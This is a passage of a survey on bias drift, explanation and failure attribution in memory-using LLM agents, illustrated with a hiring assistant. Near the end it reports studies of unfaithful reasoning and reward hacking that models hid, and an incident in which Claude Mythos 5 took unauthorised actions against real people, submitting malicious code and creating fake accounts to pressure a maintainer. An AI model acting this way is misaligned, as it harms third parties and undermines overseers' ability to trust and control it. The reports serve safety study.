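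Drift varied widely between models. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash barely drifted, even with the most remarks. The large open-weight models DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-Next-80B drifted more. Llama-3.2-3B, which is far smaller, also resisted drift, and Ma and colleagues suggest that it picks up less from its context.

The memory system also affected how much dispersion changed. The table shows how much average dispersion changed between the start and turn 80 for two models at the highest rate of remarks. The last two columns show the same change when a separate model checked the memories and tagged the biased ones.

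| Agent and memory system | No tags | Tags from DeepSeek-V3.1 | Tags from Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Mem0 | +5.65 | +2.55 | +6.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, LangMem | +2.31 | +1.05 | +1.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Letta | +1.72 | +0.98 | +1.75 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Mem0 | +0.72 | +0.35 | +0.50 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, LangMem | +2.43 | +1.10 | +2.55 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Letta | +0.23 | +0.12 | +0.21 |

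The published starting scores imply that DeepSeek's average dispersion was about 7.2 before the first turn, so a rise of 5.65 is large. With Mem0, Claude 3 Haiku drifted far less than DeepSeek, but with LangMem it drifted slightly more.

A tag names the kind of bias and its direction, so that the agent can treat the remark as the user's opinion. Tags from DeepSeek cut the drift by 43–55%. Tags from Llama did little and sometimes coincided with more drift, so the model that was hardest to influence was also poor at spotting the bias. With LangMem, a fixed instruction to stay neutral cut the drift by only 4% for DeepSeek and 15% for Claude. According to the researchers, the instruction often made models overcompensate in favour of marginalised groups, which also raises the dispersion. The paper's abstract describes tagging when the agent writes a memory, but its method section describes tagging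 at retrieval, so a developer copying the method would have to choose between the two.

In a further experiment, the remarks in each run concerned only one domain. When the researchers measured a different domain, dispersion rose in 70% of cases. For example, remarks that blamed poor people for being unreliable often coincided with lower scores for racial minorities. Random variation alone would produce a rise in about half the cases, so this is evidence that the effect sometimes spreads to other domains, but not that it generally does. Remarks about age often reduced the other biases, perhaps because they drew the model's attention to speed and efficiency.

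### What injected remarks can show

The experiment shows that a remark made while asking an exam question can affect how a model later scores a stranger. The runs without remarks are the controls. Ma and colleagues plot these controls but don't report their values, and the table measures change from the first turn instead of from the controls, so some of the drift may come from having a long memory, whatever it contains.

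The experiment does not show how much drift occurs in ordinary use. At the highest rate, almost a third of the user's messages contained a prejudice, and a model wrote these messages from a list of stereotypes. Most people make such remarks less often. But a hiring manager with one settled prejudice might repeat it for years, and the experiment's 100 turns would not capture that.

A flat curve also doesn't mean a model is fair. Before the first turn, Gemini 3 Flash gave people of high socioeconomic status an average of 92.7 and people of low status 32.6. Memory did not cause this gap. Income may be relevant to some credit decisions, but a gap that size needs a justification.

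Memory systems may give users' opinions extra weight in general. *Recalling Too Well* tested Mem0 and two other systems, and found that models using them deferred to users' beliefs on science questions two to four times as often as they did with an ordinary chat history.

### Biases that nobody put there

An agent can also form a prejudice from its own results. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, had models fill 40 job openings in an imaginary city. Each opening had one applicant from each of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The model's goal was to make as many successful hires as possible, and after each hire it learned whether the hire had succeeded. Applicants from every group had a 90% chance of success in every job.

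The researchers sorted the jobs into four types and used an index to measure how unevenly each group was spread across them. The index runs from 0, where every group is spread evenly, to 2, where each group gets only one type of job.

| Who chose | Index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| Human participants | 0.84 |
| Leading models of 2025, average | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
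| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

With most models, the jobs each group ended up in changed from run to run, so the pattern came mainly from each run's history, not from training. If a Tufa doctor succeeded early on, the model tended to keep hiring Tufa doctors. As in the policing loop, it learned nothing about the applicants it passed over. Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of the older Claude 3 Haiku. Newer models usually do better on single-prompt bias tests, so those tests would have suggested the opposite trend.

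It was reasonable for the models to repeat past choices, because everyone had a 90% success rate and the instructions included no reason to spread the jobs around. When the researchers added a bonus that shrank each time a model hired from the same group for the same type of job, nearly all the models except Gemini tied groups to job types less than random assignment would. Asking the models to be fair helped much less. Wu and colleagues note that such a bonus can reduce successful hires if the groups differ in something relevant, such as education.

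Real job applications also contain more than a group label. In a similar task about where to resettle refugees, giving the models each person's age and education reduced the sorting by ethnic group, often to near-random levels. Details such as hair colour helped less. A hiring agent that reads full CVs may therefore be less prone to such sorting than the models in the game were. But the game started with an empty history and no prejudiced user, so it is better evidence than the injection study that bias can develop without anyone supplying it.

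### Memory of the user and emotional reasoning

Memory can affect how well an agent serves the person it remembers. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a standard test of emotional understanding. One item asks how Kevin is most likely to feel after an unexpected promotion, and the correct answer is joy. The researchers added a profile to the model's memory that described the user as either advantaged, with money and useful connections, or disadvantaged. The profile should have made no difference, because Kevin's feelings do not depend on who is asking.

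| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.9% | 64.9% | 62.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 58.7% | 65.6% |

Adding a user profile significantly changed the results of 11 of the 15 models, nearly always for the worse. Several of the stronger models did worse for disadvantaged users, but for Claude and Llama this gap was much smaller than the loss from having any profile. Qwen2.5 7B did better for disadvantaged users. The evidence that irrelevant memories distort reasoning is therefore stronger than the evidence that they always disadvantage the same people.

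Fang and colleagues also trained two small models on 500 examples in which the better answer treated the profile as irrelevant. In one model, the gap in favour of advantaged users shrank from 1.7 to 0.4 percentage points. In the other, a 5.5-point gap in their favour became a 2.3-point gap in favour of disadvantaged users. Both models became slightly worse at following instructions.

### Bias in groups of agents

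Some developers let several models discuss a decision, hoping they will correct one another. Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, using two standard datasets, one about credit risk and one about whether a person earns more than $50,000. They had groups of three different models debate each case for up to five rounds, then compared results for men and women.

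The groups were usually slightly fairer than their members. In the median comparison, the accuracy gap between men and women fell by 3% on the income data and 8% on the credit data. But in the worst 1% of comparisons, the gap more than doubled. In one group, the members' individual gaps ranged from 0.108 to 0.115, while the group's gap was 0.133 or 0.136, depending on how the members shared their answers. Another group had a smaller gap than any of its members.

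Madigan and colleagues conclude that a developer has to test the group as a whole, because the members' scores do not predict its behaviour. This is sound advice, but the evidence for dramatic increases is weaker than it looks. They report rises of up to tenfold relative to a single model's gap, but a gap close to zero can grow tenfold and still be small. The income test also used only 488 people, so a change from 0.11 to 0.13 may well be due to chance.

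### When is it fair to treat people differently?

People use an agent with memory partly because it treats them differently from other users. Suppose a job-search agent has stored that a user has to be home by four to collect her son, so it shows her part-time jobs near her home, most of which pay less than the full-time ones. If it would show the same jobs to a father who had given the same constraint, it is acting on her request and not on her sex. It would be stereotyping if it had inferred the constraint only from a record that she was a mother. A tester can distinguish the two cases by changing the parent's sex in the record and running the search again.

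The case gets harder over a year. She applies for the jobs she sees, and the agent records them as her preferences and narrows its searches. Her son starts taking the bus home, but nobody tells the agent. Each search still follows from something she said or did, yet she has missed months of better-paid openings that she could have taken. If more mothers than fathers mention collecting children, women who use the service will see lower-paid jobs on average than men, although the agent never used anyone's sex.

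Personalisation of this kind is justified as long as the user still has the need it serves and would confirm it if asked. The agent could show her what it has filtered out and ask from time to time whether the limit still applies. It could also include an occasional full-time listing to test the assumption, much as the bonus in the hiring game made models try other groups.

Her agreement can settle the matter because she bears most of the consequences. In recruitment, the agent personalises for the recruiter, but the candidates bear the consequences. Gharat, Agrawal and Patro (2025), in *From Personalization to Prejudice*, simulated a recruitment agent that remembers which candidates each recruiter has shortlisted. Its personalised lists resembled recruiters' past choices more closely than ordinary search results (average similarity 0.52 versus 0.41), so recruiters would probably have liked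 them.

To measure how memory affected the ranking, the researchers gave the agent ten men and ten women to rank for each job. They calculated the men's share of attention, giving more weight to higher places on the list. Reranking raised this share from 53% to 58% for recruiters whose memory favoured men, and lowered it from 52% to 40% for those whose memory favoured women. When personalisation also shaped the search, the men's shares were 69% and 21% respectively. Some of this wider gap reflects the jobs themselves, because the recruiters' simulated choices followed the existing balance of men and women in each profession.

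Removing explicit signs of gender from the memories and biographies brought the shares to 56% and 40%. Some information about gender remained in words such as "actress" and "husband". The agent also still ranked less relevant candidates above more relevant ones of the opposite sex. Reranking made this worse in 57% of cases, compared with 77% when the explicit signs of gender were present.

A recruiter's past choices can reflect both a legitimate preference, such as for experience with a certain kind of client, and an illegitimate one, such as for men. The agent sees only the choices, not the reasons for them, so a recruiter should have to state the job-related reason for a preference before the agent applies it to new candidates. "Manager prefers local candidates" would not pass as written because it omits the reason for the preference, which was a concern about staff leaving.

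### Per decision, per person or per population

Judging each decision separately is practical because a tester can change one detail, rerun the case and see whether the result changes. But each hire in the invented city looked reasonable, and the sorting appeared only across 40 hires. To detect bias that comes from state, the tester also has to vary the history.

Judging fairness by population means comparing rates between groups, and the result depends on which decisions the auditor counts together. Bommasani and colleagues studied about 4 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all screened by one company's software. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. When each position was checked separately, 10.6% failed the rule for Black applicants, and those positions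 received a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) explains that a tool can look fair on average if it often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs.

The same data show why a person's whole history matters. Applicants played a set of computer games, and the company reused their results for any further application within 330 days, so one poor performance could hurt several applications. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% received no recommendation. At the average rejection rate of 41.8%, independent decisions would have produced about 3%. A baseline that allowed for differences between positions also predicted significantly fewer people rejected for every position they applied for than there actually were. By contrast, in an earlier study that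 sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms, the number of applicants whom every firm rejected was about what independent decisions would produce.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) dispute the idea that a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work. With 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be left without a job whether the firms share a ranking or each use their own. A candidate who comes second at one firm may come first at the next, because the winner has left the pool. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when one algorithm produces all the results.

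This is right about the number of people left out in a single round of hiring, but it leaves open whether the same people lose in every round. Bommasani and colleagues also counted recommendations, not jobs. If the ranking and the stored results stay the same, the ten people at the bottom this year are likely to be there next year too, and ten people who are each out of work for five years are worse off than fifty who are each out of work for one. As Hedden and Raghavan note, though, firms can change a shared algorithm or add some randomness to it, which would spread the losses.

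The company would learn little about the hiring assistant from comparing groups alone. Suppose 75 men and 75 women apply, and the assistant passes 30 men and 21 women. The ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.70, below four-fifths, but the difference is not statistically significant (z = 1.55, where the rule requires 1.96). The company can get better evidence by also running the reset test with each applicant's sex changed. It can repeat those runs as often as it likes without waiting for more people to apply.

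## Explaining a run instead of a single output

If the hiring assistant rejects an applicant, she may ask why, and the company may want to know whether the assistant made a mistake. The cause may be a note from three weeks earlier in the agent's run, a failed tool call or something another agent did, but classical explanation methods would explain the rejection only in terms of her application.

### Explaining one prediction

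In *Explainability of Large Language Models*, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) call a model interpretable if people can understand it directly, as with a small decision tree. More complex models need a further method to explain their outputs, such as LIME, SHAP or counterfactual explanation. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that LIME and SHAP can treat the model as a black box and study only how its output changes with its input.

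Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME in 2016. Suppose a classifier labels a job advert as an IT job. LIME makes many copies of the advert with random words deleted and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Formally, it looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g),

where L measures how badly g imitates the classifier f, πₓ is the weight for closeness to the advert x, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The explanation is a short list of words with scores, such as a positive score for "software" and a negative one for "accounting". It holds only for adverts much like this one, and a new set of random deletions can change it.

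SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation. Let N be the set of n features and let v(S) be the model's output when it has only the features in S. The share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. This is the average change in the output when feature i joins, taken over every order in which the features could join.

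For example, suppose a bank's model gives a typical applicant a 40% chance of repaying a loan. One applicant's high income alone raises this to 60%, her long employment alone raises it to 50%, and both together raise it to 90%. Income adds 20 points if it is counted first and 40 if it is counted second, so its share is the average, 30. Employment adds 10 or 30, so its share is 20. The shares add up to the full 50-point rise. To leave a feature out, SHAP usually fills in values from other applicants, so the result depends on whom the bank compares her with.

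Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanation in 2017. It gives the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′,

where d is the distance between the real input x and the altered input x′, and y′ is the desired output. A bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved the loan if she had earned €2,000 more. This is useful advice if she can act on it, though the smallest change could also be one she can't make, such as being younger.

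### Do Shapley values fail for agents?

In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) argue that methods such as SHAP and LIME cannot reliably diagnose failures in an agent's run. However, the mathematics behind these methods still holds when the parts of a system depend on one another.

Suppose an agent has a planner, a search tool and a calculator, and completes its task only if all three work. Then v is 1 for the full set and 0 for any smaller set. A component changes the result only if it joins last, which happens in two of the six possible orders, so each component receives one third of the credit. The equal split is sensible because all three are equally indispensable.

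Suppose today's run failed because the search tool returned an outdated page. The shares are still one third each, and would be the same if the calculator had failed instead. They describe what the system needs in general but not what went wrong in this run.

The same formula can answer that question if v(S) is instead defined as 1 when repairing the components in S would have made this run succeed, and 0 otherwise. Here v(S) is 1 exactly when S includes the search tool, so the search tool receives the whole share.

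It is hard to find out what would have happened after each repair. Ten components give 1,024 sets to test, and 50 steps give about 10¹⁵. Each test also needs several runs because the agent's output is random. Testing only a sample of the orders reduces the number of runs. But unlike features such as income and employment, steps can't be added in any order, since a calculation at step 40 may need the page that the agent found at step 12. The formula therefore works for agents only if it doesn't treat the steps of a run as interchangeable features.

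### Four questions in one "why"

People who ask why an agent failed may want any of four answers. In the hiring example, the assistant noted that the manager preferred local candidates, then rejected a well-qualified woman who lives 60 kilometres away.

| Question | Answer in the example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Why this action? | The assistant sent the rejection because her score was below the cut-off | The context at that step, and tests that change it |
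| Why this outcome? | The note lowered her score, and nobody had to approve the rejection | Reruns without the note or with a person's approval |
| Where did it go wrong? | On the first Monday, when the assistant turned a remark about staff leaving into a preference for local people | The record of that session, and reruns with a better note |
| Who is answerable? | Probably the company, which let the assistant reject people without review | Contracts, law, and who could have prevented it |

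LIME and SHAP were made to explain a single output, which is similar to answering the question about the action. The answers to the other questions involve events outside the current input.

Who is answerable depends on people's duties as well as on causes, so experiments on the agent cannot settle it. Zhu and colleagues list the lack of infrastructure for accountability among the main risks of agent systems. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) likewise find in *Transparency in Agentic AI* that research has paid too little attention to accountability for whole runs. Some technical papers use "responsible agent" to mean a program, such as the one that browses the web, rather than a person or company that must answer for the result.

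### A comparison of static and agentic explanations

Chaduvula and colleagues tested explanations of both single outputs and agent runs. For single outputs, they trained two classifiers to recognise IT job adverts and checked whether the explanations ranked the most important words in the same order after a slight change to the input. They measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. A simple model based on word frequencies scored 0.86, and a small neural network scored 0.61.

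The agent experiments used 50 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, run with OpenAI's o4-mini, and 33 web research tasks from AssistantBench, run with GPT-4.1. GPT-5 then read the record of each run without seeing the result and marked violations of six rules, such as choosing suitable tools, recovering from errors and tracking state consistently.

On the airline tasks, GPT-5 flagged inconsistent state tracking in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. The agent succeeded in 37.5% of the flagged runs, about half the 73.5% success rate in the others.

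These percentages rest on only 16 flagged runs, 10 of which failed. A gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time (Fisher's exact test). But the researchers made twelve such comparisons (six rules on two benchmarks). If the comparisons were independent, at least one gap this unlikely would appear by chance in roughly a quarter of such studies. The percentages also imply 31 successful runs, but the paper's summary lists 28.

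AssistantBench showed no such link, but two successful runs were hardly enough to reveal one. For this benchmark, the paper highlights poor tool choice, which GPT-5 flagged in 48% of failures and in neither success. Even if tool choice had nothing to do with success, there would be about a 29% chance that neither success was flagged.

The link between state tracking and failure is plausible and fits the experiments on persistent errors described earlier. But even a well-established link wouldn't prove that poor tracking caused the failures, since difficult tasks could cause both.

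The broader comparison does not show that one kind of explanation works better than the other, because the tests used different tasks and models and measured different things. The job-advert test measured whether explanations were stable, though a stable explanation can still be wrong. The agent tests measured whether rule violations accompanied failure.

Chaduvula and colleagues trained a small model to predict success on the airline tasks from the six flags, then applied SHAP to it. SHAP ranked alignment with the user's intent, state tracking and correct tool use as the most influential. They conclude that SHAP can summarise patterns across runs but cannot locate a failure within one. However, the flags contained no information about steps, so no method that used only the flags could have located a failure. A fairer test would plant a known error in a run and check whether both methods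 can find it. Explaining whole runs is still useful because the cause of an action may lie many steps before it.

### The decisive step

Failure attribution means finding the step or component responsible for a failed run. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When collection to test whether language models can do this. The collection has 184 records of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Automatically generated teams produced 126 of the records, which have at most 10 steps each. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system, and have up to 130 steps.

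Each record has a label for the decisive step. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the run that would have followed from correcting the mistake at step t. Step t is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0.

If several steps qualify, the label goes to the earliest.

The decisive step can differ from both the first fault and the visible symptom. Suppose the hiring assistant has to invite the three best applicants to an interview:

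- At step 4, it misreads one applicant's twelve years of experience as two. At step 9, it reads the CV again and corrects her score.
- At step 14, it sorts the scores in the wrong direction, so the weakest applicants come first.
- At step 20, it invites the three weakest applicants.

The first fault is at step 4 and the symptom appears at step 20, but step 14 is decisive because correcting it would have saved the run. If only step 4 had been corrected, the assistant would still have sorted the list wrongly at step 14. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) follows the same reasoning and tells its annotators not to choose a mistake that the agent later corrects.

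*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from Who&When in which a system had to count the films that appeared on both of two lists of popular films. One agent retrieved the correct table at step 12. At step 16, another agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* in tenth place and instead counted *Wonder Woman 1984*, the film just below it. At step 19, the system answered that the lists had five films in common, when they had six. The last step only repeated the earlier mistake, so someone who looked at that step alone would not see where the error began.

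Papers on failure attribution differ in what they mean by correcting a step. Zhang and colleagues write that the actions after the corrected step are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Read literally, this would make step 4 decisive in the hiring example, because a run with no mistakes from step 4 onwards would succeed. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the run continue from the corrected step, which makes step 14 decisive. This version is more useful to a developer, who can fix one mistake but can't assume that the agent will make no others.

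Both versions also treat success after a correction as certain, although an agent may succeed in some reruns and fail in others. One way to allow for this is to let V(t) be the chance of success if the agent continues from the state it was in after step t. The values for the hiring run might be:

| Step | Event | V(t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | 80% |
| 4 | Misreads a CV | 70% |
| 9 | Corrects the score | 80% |
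| 14 | Sorts the list wrongly | 10% |
| 20 | Sends the invitations | 0% |

The largest drop in the chance of success is at step 14. The misreading at step 4 was a real fault, but it lowered the chance by only 10 points because the assistant had a good chance of noticing it. Like Shapley shares, the changes add up to the whole loss of 80 points, but unlike Shapley shares, they take the order of events into account. The values depend on the agent as well as on the mistake. An agent that always checked its list before sending anything would have a much higher chance of success after step 14.

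### How well models find it

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues' best method for finding the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and their best for finding the decisive step was right 14.2%. These tests used GPT-4o, and newer models do much better. The table shows how often each method found the exact step.

| Method | Short records | Long records |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
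| GPT-4o, reading one step at a time (Zhang and colleagues) | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o with error tracing (Liao and colleagues) | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, simple prompt | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, simple prompt | 52.4% | 35.7% |

The last two rows come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Their percentages correspond to 63 short records and 28 long ones, so the score of 39.3% means 11 correct answers out of 28.

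Liao and colleagues' method starts from the wrong final answer and traces back through the information that led to it. It then works forward, marking where an error entered, spread or was corrected, and separately looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. Finally, the model judges which repair would have made the run succeed. With this method, GPT-4o performed about as well as much newer models given simple prompts.

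Deng and colleagues report the best result on the whole collection, 52.7%, using GLM-5.2. Their method maps which steps used information from which earlier steps, then follows each suspected error through the map. When GLM-5.2 simply read the whole record and named a step, it was right only 17.9% of the time. That score rises to 46.7% if answers one step away also count, so part of the simple method's problem may be miscounting steps. Within three steps, the two methods are almost equal, at 71.7% and 68.5%. Getting within three steps is easy in records of ten steps or fewer, but a developer willing to read a few neighbouring steps may gain little from the more elaborate method.

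Imperfect diagnoses can still be useful. Deng and colleagues gave their diagnoses to a system that writes advice for agents from past runs, and accuracy on later tasks rose by 6 to 15 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues found that even their weak methods correctly identified which agent in Magentic-One caused the most failures overall.

### How reliable are the answers?

These scores measure agreement with human labels, which are uncertain. Three experts spent 84 hours on Who&When, or about 27 minutes per record, and were initially unsure about 15–30% of their labels. Nobody reran the systems to check whether correcting the chosen step led to success. Earlier evidence also suggests that faults often precede the labelled step.

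Agreement can be much worse on long runs. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), pairs of annotators chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. People agree far more often about the quality of individual steps. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to mark each step as helpful, neutral or harmful, and two annotators agreed on 89.1% of steps. The annotators could consult labels suggested by models, but a separate group who worked without these suggestions matched the final labels on 84% of steps.

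Models are also better at judging individual steps than at finding where a run first went wrong. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model that Fan and colleagues tested, judged 81.6% of steps correctly but identified the first harmful step, or the absence of one, in only 65.8% of runs.

Planting an error gives a more certain label, because the researchers know where they put it. Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When, adds an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and lets the run continue. Deng and colleagues' method found the exact step in 80.3% of 300 such runs.

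Planted errors can be easy to find without following the run, though. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined the two systems in Who&When Pro that record the agent's reasoning. A simple classifier given only the words of one step's reasoning at a time found 95% of the errors in one system and all of them in the other. In one of the systems, the reasoning also stopped after the planted error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time.

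Xu and Gao fine-tuned models on these labels. The models scored almost 100%, but lost 31 to 99 points when the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps. Models without this fine-tuning lost at most 9 points, so they were probably not using the shortcut. Deng and colleagues did not fine-tune their models on the labels either, so the models' score of 80.3% may reflect real diagnosis. However, the planted errors were also easier to find than natural failures. When asked only to name the step, GLM-5.2 was right on 69.7% of the planted errors, compared with 17.9% of the natural failures in Who&When.

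### Can an agent explain itself?

It would be much simpler to ask the agent what went wrong, or to read the reasoning it wrote as it worked. Such an account is faithful if it reports what produced the behaviour. An unfaithful account can still be convincing, and can even describe a good reason for the action.

To test whether a model's stated reasons reveal what caused its answer, researchers need a cause that they control. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and wrote reasons to support it, but almost never mentioned the pattern. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points.

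The same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested faithfulness by cutting a model's reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it. If the answer stays the same whatever the reasoning contains, the reasoning probably did not produce it. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

Reasoning models, which write long notes before they answer, have not removed the problem. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The researchers also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring let them earn rewards for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most settings they mentioned it in less than 2% of cases.

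These rates may understate how useful written reasoning is. A model can copy an answer from a hint without writing anything down, but it may need notes for a long calculation, and those notes are then more likely to show how it reached the result. The models tested are also old.

A model's answers can also leave out information present inside it. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of seven small open models while the models read Who&When records. The classifiers found the decisive step in 37–48% of the short records, while the models, each given its best prompt, found it in 11–24%. The researchers conclude that the models contain more information about the decisive step than their answers show. However, the classifiers learned from labelled examples and the prompted models did not, so the classifiers may have picked up surface cues like those that Xu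 and Gao found.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model also had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

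Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, October 2026). The model often used invalid arguments to conclude that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

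The talk of a simulation may have been an excuse for attacks that had another cause. The invalid arguments and the separate answers fit this explanation but don't prove it. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make models harder to monitor. They advise evaluators to treat harmful behavior as important evidence that a model does not reliably act as intended, even when its reasoning mentions a simulation.

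A model's answers to separate questions about harm are limited evidence of why it acted as it did during a run. The context of a direct question differs from that of a half-finished hacking task, which can change the model's output. The answer shows that the model could recognise the harm, but not what it was responding to during the run. Whatever the cause, this is worrying for anyone who relies on the agent, because it may still do what it has called harmful.

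### When the cause is no longer in the record

An agent with state may also be unable to explain itself because the cause has disappeared. This can happen in three ways.

Some harnesses remove the model's earlier reasoning from the context after each turn to save space. If the user asks at step 50 why the agent chose a supplier at step 10, the model has to infer a likely reason from what remains, much as an outsider would. Its answer may sound sincere and make sense, but it isn't a memory of the decision.

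Summarizing a long conversation causes a similar loss. The harness's summary may keep the choice of supplier but omit the web page that led to it.

Memory can also change after a decision. Suppose the hiring manager finds and deletes the line about local candidates in the fourth week. In the sixth week, the rejected applicant complains, and the company asks the assistant to explain the decision. The assistant opens her application and the job description, sees no mention of distance, and replies that other candidates had more relevant experience, which nothing in its current state contradicts.

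To prevent this, the harness has to keep a separate record that the agent can't edit. For each step, the record should contain the exact text the model received, its output, the tool results, the versions of the model and harness, and the contents of the memory file at that moment. Raza and colleagues include memory events among the things a transparent agent system should record. They also propose, as do Chaduvula and colleagues, a standard package that links each explanation to its evidence and to the results of any checks. Such records hold a lot of personal information, so keeping them puts privacy at risk.

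A complete record of a run still has to be interpreted. *Failure as a Process* (2026) studied 1,794 runs of coding agents, totalling more than 63,000 steps. The logs contained every action but did not show where a chain of errors began, so people had to read the failed runs and decide where it started. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted these labels, and two people checked each one.

### Stated reasons, logs and replay

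The most direct way to test a suspected cause is to change one thing and replay the run from just before the step in question. The reset test does this by replacing the agent's state with a clean one. A tester can also change a single tool result, a sentence in a memory or one of the agent's own actions. The three kinds of evidence compare as follows.

| Evidence | What it is good for | Main weakness |
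|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons | Suggesting causes to test | They may omit the real cause |
| Log | Establishing what the agent read and did | Much of what it read may have had no effect |
| Replay with one change | Testing whether a particular cause mattered | It needs many runs and a restorable state |

The assistant's stated reason for rejecting the applicant is her lack of relevant experience. The log shows that the line about local candidates was in the assistant's context when it scored her, so the line may have influenced the decision, but so may any of the hundreds of other sentences in the log. In the replay described earlier, the assistant rejected her in 18 of 20 runs with the line and 3 of 20 without it, so the line mattered a great deal and the stated reason was at best incomplete.

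A further replay can show where the error entered. Suppose the company replaces the line with the manager's actual remark, that the last two people hired from out of town left within a year, and the assistant now rejects the applicant in 5 of 20 runs. Most of the rejections then came from the way the assistant shortened the remark on the first Monday, not from the remark itself, so the developer should change how the assistant takes notes. This test requires a log of that first session, because the manager's words would otherwise be lost.

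Most current methods of failure attribution do not test whether a repair works. Liao and colleagues and Deng and colleagues have a model judge whether it would have worked. This takes fewer resources than trying the repair, and it is the only option if no one can restore the environment. But the definition of a decisive step requires an experiment, and these methods only predict its result.

Like the reset test, a replay needs repeated runs with and without the change. Estimating V(t) after every step of a 20-step run would take 400 runs at 20 runs per step. If the chance of success has only one large drop, the tester can find it by starting in the middle and repeatedly halving the range, which takes about five checkpoints, or 100 runs.

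Changing one thing at a time can miss the causes of a failure when each is sufficient on its own. Suppose the assistant sorts the list wrongly and later attaches the wrong email addresses to the names, and either mistake alone would ruin the run. If a tester corrects only one, the run still fails, so neither mistake is decisive under Liao and colleagues' definition. A tester who also tries correcting both will see the run succeed. Shapley values handle this case well, giving each mistake half the blame when v(S) again stands for success after repairing the mistakes in S.

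A replay shows how this agent would have behaved in a copy of its environment, so the result is less certain when the original run depended on live websites or other people's replies.

The applicant can't run any of these tests. She has only the reasons the company gives her. If the company takes those from the assistant without checking them, she may spend months gaining experience when the real obstacle was her address.

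## Where the four properties conflict

Suppose a hiring assistant rejects an applicant because of something it stored in a session weeks earlier. The company can explain the rejection only if it kept the log of that session, but the log also contains other applicants' private details, which is a reason to delete it. The four properties often conflict in this way because the same stored state serves several purposes with opposite requirements.

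| Purpose | What the company needs from the stored state |
|---|---|
| Explaining a decision | Everything the model read, unaltered |
| Preventing repeated errors | Correct, relevant records and few traces of old mistakes |
| Protecting privacy | As little personal information as possible, for a short time |
| Checking fairness | Each applicant's group, which the assistant should not use |

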